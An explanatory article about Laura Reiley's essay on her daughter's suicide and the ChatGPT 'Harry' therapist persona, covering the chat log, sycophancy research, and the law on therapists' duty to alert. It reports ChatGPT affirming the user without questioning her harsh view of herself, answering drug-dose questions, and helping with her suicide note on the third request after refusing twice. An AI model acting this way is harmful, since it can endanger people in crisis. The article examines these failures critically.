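# Laura Reiley's essay on her daughter and ChatGPT, and the debate on what chatbots owe users in crisis

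## Laura Reiley and her essay

On 18 August 2025 The New York Times published *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, an opinion essay by the American journalist Laura Reiley. Reiley's only child, Sophie Rottenberg, had died by suicide that February, aged 29. In July Sophie's best friend went through her laptop and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Sophie had set it up to act as a therapist named Harry. In early November 2024 she wrote to it that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving, and the reply urged her to reach out to someone. She kept these thoughts from her human therapist. Her parents learned in December that she was suicidal, but Sophie presented it as a crisis that was already passing.

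Reiley describes her daughter as an extrovert who made people laugh, a public health policy analyst who had left her job to travel for a while and had no history of mental illness. In her last months she had anxiety, low mood and physical symptoms that suggested a hormonal problem. When she died, the family was still trying to find out whether depression was upsetting her hormones or her hormones were affecting her mood. This uncertainty counts against reading the essay as a story with a single cause.

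Reiley writes that a chatbot, unlike a human therapist, has no duty to alert someone who could act when a user is in danger, and she asks whether it should have one. She also argues that the chatbot's tendency to affirm what users say helped Sophie hide how ill she was.

She qualifies both. She writes that a human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had Sophie committed against her will, but adds, "We can't know if that would have saved her." She also acknowledges that fear of those steps may have kept Sophie from being honest with her human therapist. She grants that "Harry said many of the right things", including advice to seek professional support, and states that "Harry didn't kill Sophie". She offers a few suggestions but otherwise leaves the remedy to "smarter minds than mine". Below the essay, the newspaper printed the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline,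 which people in the United States can call or text, and a disclosure that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

### ChatGPT, and what Harry was

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot built by OpenAI. It answers questions and requests in fluent text on almost any subject, using a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of writing to predict which words should come next. Sophie used it for a wide range of tasks. She asked it how to sweeten a kale smoothie, word a work email and train for Mount Kilimanjaro, according to The Times of London, in *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). Later she asked it to edit her job applications and suggest names for a puppy.

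People also talk to ChatGPT about their troubles, though nobody markets or regulates it as a healthcare technology. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), from the American public radio network NPR, cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

Harry came from a persona prompt, text that a user gives a chatbot to make it play a role and follow set rules. In about October 2024, Sophie copied the prompt from a post on the discussion site Reddit and pasted it into ChatGPT, which from then on answered as a therapist. Reiley and several of her interviewers speak of Sophie "downloading" Harry, but there was no app to install. Similar prompts make the same chatbot play a girlfriend or a financial adviser.

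This detail matters for the question of responsibility. A stranger, not OpenAI, wrote the role of a therapist called Harry, and Sophie chose to use it, but OpenAI's product adopted the role and kept to it after the conversation turned to suicide.

### From restaurant critic to science writer

Reiley had been a journalist for 32 years, "mostly about food", she told Stephanie Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log. AI and Mental Health*, a 2026 episode of the podcast CrisisTalk. She trained at the California Culinary Academy and cooked professionally. An internship at a food magazine led to other magazines and then to newspapers, where she was a critic for the Baltimore Sun, the San Francisco Chronicle and, for almost 11 years, the Tampa Bay Times. She also wrote four travel guides to Florida. Restaurant critics try not to let restaurants recognise them, and Reiley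 stayed nearly anonymous for 27 years before she showed her face to readers in January 2018.

Her best-known work from those years is "Farm to Fable", a 2016 series on restaurants that advertised local ingredients they did not serve. Poynter, the journalism institute, traces it to a dinner four years earlier at Bern's Steak House in Tampa, where a waiter praised specials from the restaurant's own organic farm. Reiley knew the produce was out of season in Florida, and when she drove to the farm the next week, she found grass. She told the News Media Alliance in *Five Answers With Laura Reiley* that she later got a second lead from farmers, who said restaurants bought a little from them, stopped, and left their names on the menu long afterwards.

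For the series, she spent two months checking restaurants' menu claims. She called distributors, farmers and fishermen, drove to farms, and had food genetically tested. One restaurant's "grouper" was tilapia, she wrote in *I'm the food critic that found area restaurants mislead on sourcing*, a Reddit question-and-answer session. In 2017 she was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize in criticism. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation credits the series with prompting statewide investigations.

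In February 2019 Reiley moved to the Washington Post, where she covered the business of food, and she later became a science writer at Cornell University. Her husband, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychology professor at Cornell who studies depression. Reiley calls herself "an utter amateur" on AI and mental health who has "waded in".

That is fair as far as training goes, but she has spent much of her working life asking whether products are what their sellers say they are. She talks about ChatGPT in much the same way, as a consumer product that people use in a way its maker did not intend. For "Farm to Fable" she could compare many restaurants and send the fish to a laboratory, while the essay's evidence is one set of conversations, which she read as the mother of the person who wrote them.

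### Interviews and later writing

Reiley has continued to speak about the case since the essay appeared. On 22 August 2025 she told Ireland's public broadcaster, in RTÉ's *Behind the Story*, that a stated suicide plan with a day attached should trigger an alert to the authorities, but suicidal thoughts alone should not. The interview with The Times of London, which seems to date from September, added a chronology of Sophie's last months and an explanation of persona prompts. Soon after the essay appeared, she also told New Zealand's public broadcaster, in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, that mental health professionals should help set the standards for such products. She guessed that OpenAI did not have a "phalanx" of psychiatrists and psychologists on staff. OpenAI has since said that it takes advice from a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. They are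 outside advisers, so her guess about staff may still be right.

A 2025 PBS television report by Stephanie Sy, available through Iowa PBS, described the physical illness in more detail, including hair loss, muscle wasting and tingling. In late October, Scripps News quoted Reiley as saying that chatbots lack "beneficial friction". She also said that nobody can know whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person if she had not confided in ChatGPT, an uncertainty that bears on Reiley's whole case.

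Reiley gives the fullest account of her views on legislation, and is most candid about privacy, in the CrisisTalk interview that Hepburn recorded in early 2026. She concedes that many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot cannot report them to their families or have them committed. Any duty to alert someone would remove part of that appeal.

Reiley then gave NPR the whole log of her daughter's ChatGPT conversations, nearly 1,800 pages, and its reporter showed it to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit. NPR broadcast the story, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026), on 27 July 2026 and published a longer written version on 18 August, exactly a year after the essay. Before NPR's story, the public knew the conversations mainly through the excerpts Reiley had chosen.

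On 9 October 2026 Vanity Fair published another essay by Reiley, in which she criticises OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for refusing to give researchers the conversations of users who have died. Giacomazzo's report for the magazine Complex, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, adds that Reiley has a book about Sophie on the way. Reiley uploaded the manuscript to ChatGPT and asked it to judge its own conduct. Its reply was that it had done wrong and that an apology was warranted, but that this did not prove it had caused Sophie's death. Reiley found part of the reply strikingly well put. The reply is very weak evidence, because ChatGPT tends to affirm its users and had just been given a bereaved mother's account of what it did.

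The reports disagree, mostly on small points. Reiley dates the discovery of the log to July, five months after the death, while some interviews put it at six months. Complex mentions hundreds of pages, while NPR, which had the file, counted nearly 1,800. NPR reported that Sophie moved in with her parents when her health began to fail in the autumn, but The Times reported that she lived alone until mid-December. More importantly, Scripps News reported that nobody knew Sophie was considering suicide, but Reiley's essay describes the December conversation in which Sophie told her parents.

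### No lawsuit, but a call for law

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His father testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Reiley and her husband decided not to sue. "I am not blaming AI for her death," she told The Times. In the same interview she said that if ChatGPT may be harming the millions of vulnerable people who use it, it is a faulty consumer product.

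The two statements are compatible because a product can be defective without having caused a particular death. A regulator can act on a defect even where a court would want proof that it caused the death. By not suing, Reiley has avoided having to prove that the product caused her daughter's death, since she says nobody can know whether it did. But a lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over internal documents, and what the public knows about this case comes from the user's side.

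Reiley expects AI to do "probably more good than harm", but says "we need to get a handle on the harm fairly swiftly". She told RNZ that it has a lot of potential in mental health, and she is impatient with people of her own generation who simply call it evil. She thinks more and more people will use it, and that rules assuming otherwise will fail.

That is also why she opposes a blanket ban for minors. Legislators who are "older and perhaps not super techie", she told Hepburn, reach for a prohibition because it looks safe, and it will not work. The idea was a live one: in October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to bar young users from AI companions. Reiley would rather have lawmakers work out case by case what keeps people safe, and she wants parents to be much readier to look at what a teenager is typing into a phone for eight or ten hours a day. (Her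 own daughter was 29, and no rule about minors would have reached her.)

Reiley wants legislation because she does not trust the companies to act without it. She expects businesses that depend on users' attention to avoid safeguards that interrupt a conversation, because these also reduce use. People at meetings have told her that New York City regulates a sandwich more closely than anyone regulates a chatbot. Reiley, a former restaurant critic, told NPR that this might be a little hyperbolic but was "pretty apt".

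### How far the essay travelled

Other outlets picked up the story quickly, and some dropped its qualifications. The technology site Futurism ran a report by Tangermann titled *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist*. OpenAI never offered an AI therapist, and the headline's wording encourages readers to infer that the conversations caused the death. A month after Reiley's essay appeared, *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, an essay about Altman in The Common Reader, a magazine from Washington University in St. Louis, used Sophie's death to raise the question of how anyone could engineer a program to talk safely with lonely and vulnerable people. It kept Reiley's concession that many of Harry's answers were right.

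The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people have linked to AI systems, also lists the case, as *Incident 1190*. Its editors dated the incident to the essay's publication on 18 August 2025 rather than to Sophie's death, because that was when ChatGPT's role became public. The entry names OpenAI as the alleged developer and includes Sophie and both her parents among those harmed. An automated classifier filed it under "overreliance and unsafe use" and marked the harm as unintentional. The entry is based on two reports, the essay and the interview in The Times, and Reiley is the main source for both.

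## What the chatbot said, and whether it helped her hide

Sophie used ChatGPT mostly as a personal assistant, so much of the log has nothing to do with therapy, NPR reported. The public has seen only excerpts. The messages are undated, according to The Times, so readers have to infer when she wrote them from references to events such as Thanksgiving.

### What Harry got right and wrong

When Sophie wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery and asked what to do, ChatGPT replied with a six-step plan. It told her to talk to a therapist, and to ask a doctor about medication if her depression or anxiety became unmanageable. It suggested a safety plan, which is a short list, written before a crisis, of a person's warning signs, coping steps and contacts. It told her to include the numbers of trusted friends and relatives and the national crisis line. According to Reiley's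 essay, it also advised her to limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told Allen Frances in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that limiting access is among the most effective measures in suicide prevention.

This is sound advice, like that in a good clinic leaflet, but Reiley thinks her daughter found it easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points". A bigger problem is that Sophie already had a therapist. She told Harry that she was not being truthful with the therapist, had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to. Advice to seek professional support does little for someone who is already seeing a professional and hiding her suicidal thoughts from her.

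Reiley complains that Harry claimed to be a therapist but left out much of what a therapist does. It did no risk assessment, in which a clinician asks questions to judge how likely a patient is to attempt suicide. It also didn't challenge Sophie's harsh view of herself. Reiley told RNZ that her daughter would list a loving family, good friends, financial security and good physical health, and then write that she was going to take her own life after Thanksgiving. Reiley said a therapist would have asked what in that life felt broken beyond repair.

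That message stated a plan to die by suicide at a given time or in a given way, which clinicians treat as more urgent than suicidal thoughts alone. ChatGPT's reply urged Sophie to reach out to someone at once. But through the autumn and winter it also kept giving her wellness advice, including breathing exercises, gratitude lists and tips on hydration. Reiley told The Times that when someone has named a day, "you don't suggest gratitude journalling". ChatGPT also answered questions about psychiatric drugs, including doses and interactions. Reiley's first reaction to such answers was "blind rage", though she accepts that Sophie had asked for them.

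ChatGPT's plainest failure was helping with the note Sophie left for her parents. It refused her first two requests to write the note, so OpenAI had a safeguard against this, but it complied with the third. NPR says that ChatGPT wrote the note, while Reiley's essay and The Times say that it reworked Sophie's own words.

### The persona prompt did not stop referrals

The log and Reiley's essay in The New York Times both show that Harry pointed Sophie towards professional help. In the essay, professional support is the first item in Harry's advice. Some reports say that Harry never pointed her towards help. The persona prompt told the chatbot not to send her to outside professionals, and Scripps News wrote that the program appeared to have followed this instruction. Reiley told The Times that Harry was not able to refer her daughter to any mental health professionals. She may have meant escalation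 (passing the danger on to a person who can act) rather than referral (telling the user where to find help), since she said in the same interview that chatbots have no mechanism for alerting the authorities.

ChatGPT made referrals even though Sophie's prompt told it not to. The conflict between the accounts matters because the false one offers an easy explanation, that her prompt switched off the safety features. The referrals make it harder to attribute the outcome to the prompt, and also harder to believe that a few more would have been enough. The prompt's request for confidentiality could still have encouraged Sophie to confide, and the prompt may have made referrals rarer. To find out, someone would have to run her messages through the same model with and without the prompt.

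### Whiteside's reading

Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, had struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult. She mainly criticizes the chatbot for answering Sophie's requests without responding to her state of mind. When Sophie asked for a morning routine, it gave her a three-point plan. If Whiteside knew that a patient was suicidal, she would first ask what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had happened just before it. The answers show what sets the thoughts off, and treatment can start from there.

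Whiteside also saw shame in Sophie's messages, which the chatbot neither recognised nor questioned. Reiley has come to see it too, and now thinks her daughter, who had always been successful, took falling apart as proof of failure. Whiteside said Sophie's refusal to tell her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why". She would have wanted the chatbot to tell Sophie that many people had been in the same position and had found someone to trust, and to help her work out how to tell her therapist or her parents.

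Whiteside already had a view when she read the log. In her November 2025 interview with Frances, she had discussed Sophie's case and described a letter in which she and other specialists asked OpenAI and its competitors for stronger safeguards. But her criticism is specific enough to check, and the excerpts printed by NPR and in Reiley's essay support it. In them, ChatGPT asks Sophie once what is weighing on her but never asks about the suicidal thoughts themselves.

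### Reiley's argument about hiding

Reiley argues that keeping a secret puts pressure on a person, and that Sophie might eventually have had to tell someone if she hadn't had Harry to tell. Sophie used the chatbot as "a release valve", Reiley told Hepburn, so that she could keep her secret. Reiley is therefore angry that ChatGPT praised her daughter's bravery in sharing her suicidal thoughts. She thinks it was the opposite of brave, because Sophie was telling a machine what she could not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend.

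Reiley says that ChatGPT then "corroborated everything" when it should have challenged what Sophie told it. She believes Sophie wrongly thought that she had ruined a fortunate life through her own greed and that everyone was disappointed in her. A friend or a parent who heard such things would object, either by asking why she thought so or by telling her flatly that she was wrong. Reiley calls this friction, and she thinks people need it to correct mistaken beliefs and to learn how to live with one another. She also worries that young people who let a chatbot smooth over every awkward exchange will never get practice at conflict.

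The printed excerpts contain a great deal of sympathy, but no passage in which ChatGPT agrees that Sophie is greedy or a disappointment. When she stated her plan, it told her that she was deeply valued. Reiley treats "that must be very hard for you" as another way of saying "you're right", and a person in despair may well hear it like that. On this evidence, though, ChatGPT left Sophie's beliefs about herself unexamined, which is a different failing from agreeing with them.

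The last part of the argument is that ChatGPT wrote text that made Sophie look well. After the crisis in December, her parents asked her to write down what she would do for herself each day, such as drinking a glass of water in the morning and getting some sunlight. They took the well-thought-out list she brought back as a sign of clear thinking, but ChatGPT had generated it. Reiley told Sy, Fecteau and Bloom, in *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*, that Sophie used the chatbot "almost like an Instagram filter".

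This is the best-documented part of the argument, since the list is in the log and her parents remember how they read it. But it has little to do with the chatbot's agreeableness, because a blunt, argumentative chatbot would also write a list of healthy habits for anyone who asked. It is also hard to say how much the list helped her hide. The secret had already got out in December, while Sophie was using Harry, and she then reassured her parents in person, very persuasively by Reiley's account.

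### Why chatbots agree with people

Training is part of the explanation. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of the kind people rate highly. People like agreement, so the model learns to agree, even if nobody intended that. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that models trained on such ratings come to confuse sympathy with endorsement.

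Critics also point to a commercial motive. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model is to keep users engaged for as long as possible. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry and law journal, makes a similar case. This motive is easily confused with the training effect, which would remain even if a company did not care how long people stayed.

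Researchers have measured how much chatbots agree with users and how much people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The test included 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to the community, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

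In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either agreeable or not. Those who got the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version of the paper that Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

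The agreeable chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, the result closest to Reiley's worry about isolation. But these participants were discussing everyday quarrels, and the chatbot told them they had been right, whereas Sophie was convinced she had done everything wrong. The experiments did not test whether people who talk to an agreeable chatbot confide less in others.

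Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) come closer to her situation in *What Users Cannot See*. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, answer each one with no persona, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame). Both personas scored higher on soothing than the plain chatbot. The friend persona also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on endorsing and slightly lower on reframing, while the therapist persona scored 0.10 lower on endorsing and 0.22 higher on reframing.

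These shifts are modest, but they suggest that asking a chatbot to be a therapist does not in itself make it more agreeable, which is some evidence against blaming the role. It is weak evidence about Harry, because the model tested is much newer, the therapist instruction was only two sentences long, and Chi and colleagues looked only at the first reply to each post. Sophie talked to Harry for months, and Reiley says chatbots follow their safety rules less well as a conversation goes on.

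Another of their results supports Reiley more. They asked 94 American adults to judge a sample of the replies, and the majority verdict missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The adults also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Thirty instances is a small sample, and the trained raters often disagreed about endorsement. Still, a user in distress is unlikely to recognize endorsement better than people reading about a stranger's troubles did.

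### Secrecy before chatbots

Eight days after the essay appeared, Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who teaches at the University of Denver, responded with *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), published on Speaking of Suicide. She had hidden her own suicidal thoughts at 25, long before there were chatbots, and she thinks it "unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy". She points out that people used to confide in diaries and unsent letters, though she grants that a diary does not answer.

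She has figures to back this up. In an Australian study of adolescents and young adults with suicidal thoughts, 39% said they had not told their therapist. Among American adults who reported having considered suicide, 48% said they had hidden it from a therapist or physician. About two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week before they died. (The review behind the last figure put it at 50%, without weighting the studies by size.) People hide such thoughts to protect their families, out of shame, for fear of being forced to stay in hospital, or because they do not want anyone to stop them. At least the first two reasons seem to fit Sophie.

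So Sophie could have kept silent with her therapist even without a chatbot, and her silence while using one is poor evidence that the chatbot caused it. The figures do not refute Reiley's argument that a chatbot makes hiding easier, because secrecy could be common without chatbots and still be more common with them. One detail in the essay also slightly weakens the comparison with diaries. Sophie kept journals and recorded voice memos, which her family spent many hours searching for an explanation before anyone opened the chat log, and she seems to have told Harry things that she left out of the journals and memos.

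Freedenthal believes that a suicidal person is better off confiding in a chatbot that gives good information and support than being entirely alone with their thoughts, and she warns that far fewer people would confide in one that alerted others. Her disagreement with Reiley is essentially about what Sophie would have done without Harry. Sophie lost a great deal by confiding in the chatbot if she would otherwise have told her best friend, but if she would have told nobody, she at least heard from Harry that she should get help.

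### What Reiley says about cause

Reiley's statements about cause have shifted, but less than they appear to have. In August 2025 she wrote that Harry did not kill Sophie, and in July 2026 Chatterjee reported that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death. She has also suggested from the start that things might have gone differently. Her essay suggested that reporting the danger to someone might have helped keep Sophie alive, and in October 2025 she told Sy and colleagues that a human therapist would have acted and "maybe she would still be alive". Both times she was comparing Harry with a listener who would have stepped in.

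In the NPR broadcast of 27 July 2026, and again in the written story that August, Reiley said that without Harry or any other chatbot there would "likely have been more spillover into her relationships with real people", and Sophie "might be alive today". In October 2025, though, she had told Scripps News that "we won't and can't know" this. She had had the log since July 2025, so nothing new in it can explain why she moved from "can't know" to "likely".

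The earlier answer was better. Nobody can observe how Sophie's last winter would have gone without ChatGPT. She was also ill, without a settled diagnosis, and out of work for part of that time. The log records what she typed but not what she did afterwards, and NPR could not establish whether she followed the advice or ever called the crisis line. The log also can't rule out that some of the replies helped her through bad days, and Reiley acknowledges in her essay that Harry's tips "may have helped some".

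Cases like this one also become public because somebody died. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which NPR calculated to be more than 1.35 million people. Those who talk to ChatGPT and then tell a parent do not make the news. Living users give mixed accounts. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some say that constant validation cuts people off from friends who are trying to help, while others describe it as support through a difficult time.

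To learn whether chatbots make suicidal people more secretive, researchers would have to follow many of them, with and without a chatbot, and record who tells another person about their suicidal thoughts. Randomised trials in this area are possible. The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* acknowledges one in which Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. The same editorial cites Reiley's essay as an example of AI-facilitated suicide, but doesn't mention her doubts about what would have happened without the chatbot.

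## Whether a chatbot should have to alert someone

Reiley's argument for a duty to alert has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A human therapist who hears a patient state a plan to die by suicide has to act.
2. Sophie stated such a plan to Harry, which had neither a duty to act nor any means of doing so.
3. Chatbots that people use in this way should therefore have both.

The argument covers stated plans, which Reiley distinguishes from suicidal thoughts alone. She told Hepburn that when a patient names a day and a method, a therapist must alert the civil authorities, discuss inpatient treatment and try to keep the patient safe.

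Lawyers get similar advice about their clients. The North Carolina State Bar's *A Client Threatens Suicide* suggests that the lawyer first ask whether the client is only thinking about suicide or intends it. If the client intends it, the lawyer should ask whether the risk is immediate, then whether the client has a plan and the means to carry it out.

Sophie's message is hard to place on that scale. She wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, about three weeks away, but didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. A clinician would take this very seriously, but a rule written for immediate danger might not have covered it.

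### What the law asks of therapists

Reiley is right that a therapist has to act when a patient states a plan for suicide, but she overstates how often the law specifies what the therapist must do.

The best-known duty to break a patient's confidence concerns danger to other people and comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. The court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious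 danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This duty to protect may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

Two years after *Tarasoff*, a bereaved couple asked the California Court of Appeal to extend that ruling to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), Melanie and Robert Bellah sued the psychiatrist who had treated their daughter Tammy. He had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and recorded this in his notes, but they alleged that he had not warned them how serious her condition was. The court agreed that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take preventive measures, but it refused to find a duty to tell the parents. *Tarasoff* allowed therapists to break a confidence to avert danger to others, and the court thought that a duty to disclose suicidal tendencies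 "could well inhibit psychiatric treatment".

The Bellahs lost in any case because they had sued too late, so the court did not need to decide what the psychiatrist owed them. Later courts still adopted its reasoning. In *Kockelman v. Segal* (1998), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that psychiatrists owe reasonable care to suicidal outpatients as well as hospital patients, but declined to endorse an absolute duty to prevent suicide.

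Griffin (2011), a lawyer at a California therapists' association who revised his guidance in 2022, writes that a therapist must make reasonable efforts to find out how great the risk is and then to reduce it. That could involve seeing the client more often, consulting the client's psychiatrist, arranging a hospital stay or bringing a relative into the treatment. A therapist may also tell a relative or call the police without the client's consent if the therapist believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. There is no fixed list of steps, and the law does not require the therapist's prediction to be correct.

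New York's law comes closer to the duty Reiley describes. It is relevant to at least part of this case because Sophie's parents helped her find a therapist near their home in Ithaca, according to an NPR broadcast carried by Connecticut Public (2026). Under a statute published by the New York State Senate, a mental health professional who judges that a patient is likely to cause serious harm "to self or others" must report it as soon as practicable. The report goes to the county's director of community services, as Nassau County's *Article 9.46* explains, and not to the family. New York adopted this rule in a 2013 gun-control law, largely so that officials could check whether the person had a firearms licence. A report about Sophie would have given her name to a county official, but her therapist would still have had to decide how to keep her safe.

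Other states have different rules. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, reports that 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit it and four recognise no such duty. *The Tarasoff Rule*, a survey in a psychiatry journal, lists six states with no statute or case law on the point. Both counts can mislead here because they cover threats to other people, not danger to the patient. When the patient is the one in danger, states commonly permit disclosure without requiring it. In North Carolina, for example, the UNC School of Government's *G.S. 122C-52 through 56* lists imminent danger to the client among the grounds on which staff may disclose information, but not among the disclosures they must make.

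Reiley can adapt her argument to this correction. If therapists owe suicidal patients reasonable care, she can argue that a company whose product does a therapist's work should owe its users something similar. Alerting someone would be one of several possible responses. The case against ChatGPT would also be broader, because it skipped almost all the other steps on Griffin's list, including asking Sophie about her suicidal thoughts.

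### Whether people would stop confiding

Freedenthal objected on Speaking of Suicide that many people tell chatbots things precisely because nothing will happen as a result. Miers and Yeh develop this objection in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They write that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, partly because they fear that somebody will intervene without their consent. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes an anonymous ChatGPT user who said that being able to admit to suicidal thoughts without anyone calling the police was "integral to me surviving".

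This testimony comes from people who lived, and it can't show how many would stop confiding if chatbots could alert someone. Therapists can already do so, and most patients seem to talk to them anyway. In both surveys Freedenthal cites, a minority hid suicidal thoughts from a clinician. The possibility of an alert probably does deter some people from confiding, but nobody has measured this effect for chatbots.

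Courts have given different weight to the worry that warnings will make patients keep quiet, depending on whose life was at risk. In *Tarasoff*, the Supreme Court of California called the harm that a warning might do to the patient "uncertain and conjectural" and weighed it against the life of a third person. In *Bellah*, where the patient's own life was in danger, the same worry was one reason the court found no duty to warn. The distinction makes sense because a suicidal patient who keeps quiet for fear of a warning loses the help that the duty is meant to provide. Poddar's silence would have left Tarasoff no safer either, but his treatment was not mainly for her benefit.

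Sophie's case makes the objection harder to answer. Reiley suspects that fear of involuntary commitment kept Sophie from confiding in her therapist, and writes in The New York Times that talking to a robot "had fewer consequences". If she is right, Sophie told Harry about her plan because Harry could do nothing about it. Had Sophie known that Harry could alert her parents or the police, she might have told it nothing, leaving no message to trigger an alert. A hidden alert might have worked once, but a law requiring alerts would be public, and a company that concealed such a feature would be deceiving the people it was trying to protect.

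Reiley has an answer, though she hasn't put it quite this way. If Harry was the release valve she describes, an alert could have helped even by scaring Sophie off, because the pressure to tell a person would have grown. So the dispute about alerts depends on what Sophie would have done without the chatbot. Her behaviour gives each side a little support. She hid the plan from everyone in November, but in December she told her parents herself that she was suicidal.

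### Police, liability and the missing clinician

Part of the fear of alerts is about who would respond. Miers and Yeh report that some people avoid crisis lines because they expect the police, even when the line treats the police as a last resort. The Techdirt essay adds that many women, people of colour and LGBTQ users distrust such services because of possible discrimination or forced intervention. Neither piece gives figures on how people fare after a police visit or a commitment, so they are better evidence that people fear these interventions than that the interventions cause harm. The objection is also much weaker against an alert sent to a friend the user has chosen.

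In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior warns that if companies must act on what they know, they may monitor their users less to avoid knowing. She thinks courts would probably reject such wilful blindness now that the danger is so well known. A legislature could also require monitoring, but that would worsen the opposite problem, which Lior also raises. A broad duty encourages companies to watch everybody, and governments may then want the data they collect. She would keep the duty narrow, with it taking effect once software has flagged a conversation and a person has reviewed it.

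Miers and Yeh argue instead that a company that fears lawsuits will push a crisis line at the first hint of sadness or end the conversation, and that either can leave a user feeling worse. How likely this is depends on what the company would be liable for. Griffin points out that a client's suicide does not in itself prove that the therapist failed in their duty. A duty modelled on this would penalise a company for ignoring a suicide plan that its staff had read, but not for every death. Companies would still have some incentive to respond in the ways Miers and Yeh describe, since even a weak claim can force a small company to settle if a judge lets it go ahead.

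Another objection is that a chatbot is not a clinician. The best legal support for this objection is the Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a 24-year-old who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The court ruled that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty even to refer a suicidal person to a professional, and that knowing about the danger does not create one. It also worried that people most in need of help would stay away for fear that their "private disclosures could subject them to involuntary commitment". By that standard, ChatGPT did more than the law required, because it referred Sophie to professional help.

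But the pastors counselled without pay, and the court stressed that it did not want to burden voluntary, noncommercial help, whereas ChatGPT is a commercial product. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), wonders whether a therapist's duty to warn might be appropriate where someone is "substituting chat for a therapist". He was discussing violence, but the description also fits Sophie. Lior adds that AI companies owe users much weaker confidentiality than therapists owe patients, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with their other obligations. This is true in law, though users who have confided in a chatbot may not see it that way.

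The better reply to *Nally* is that a chatbot could recognise a stated plan and hand the judgement to someone with training, so nobody needs to treat it as a clinician. The North Carolina State Bar similarly lets a lawyer consult a mental health professional about a client's threat, while disclosing no more than necessary.

### How often an alert would be wrong

That person could have an enormous amount to read. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports an estimate from OpenAI's internal analysis that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Out of 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people.

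If a detector caught 90% of the 1.35 million and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would produce about 1.2 million correct alerts and 9 million false ones every week. Only about 12% of its alerts would be right. These rates are invented for illustration and do not describe OpenAI's system. Most alerts would be false, even with a 1% false alarm rate, because the other users outnumber the 1.35 million by more than 600 to one.

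| Whom the detector looks for | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 million users with explicit signs | 1% | 1.2 million | 9 million | 12% |
| 1.35 million users with explicit signs | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 57% |
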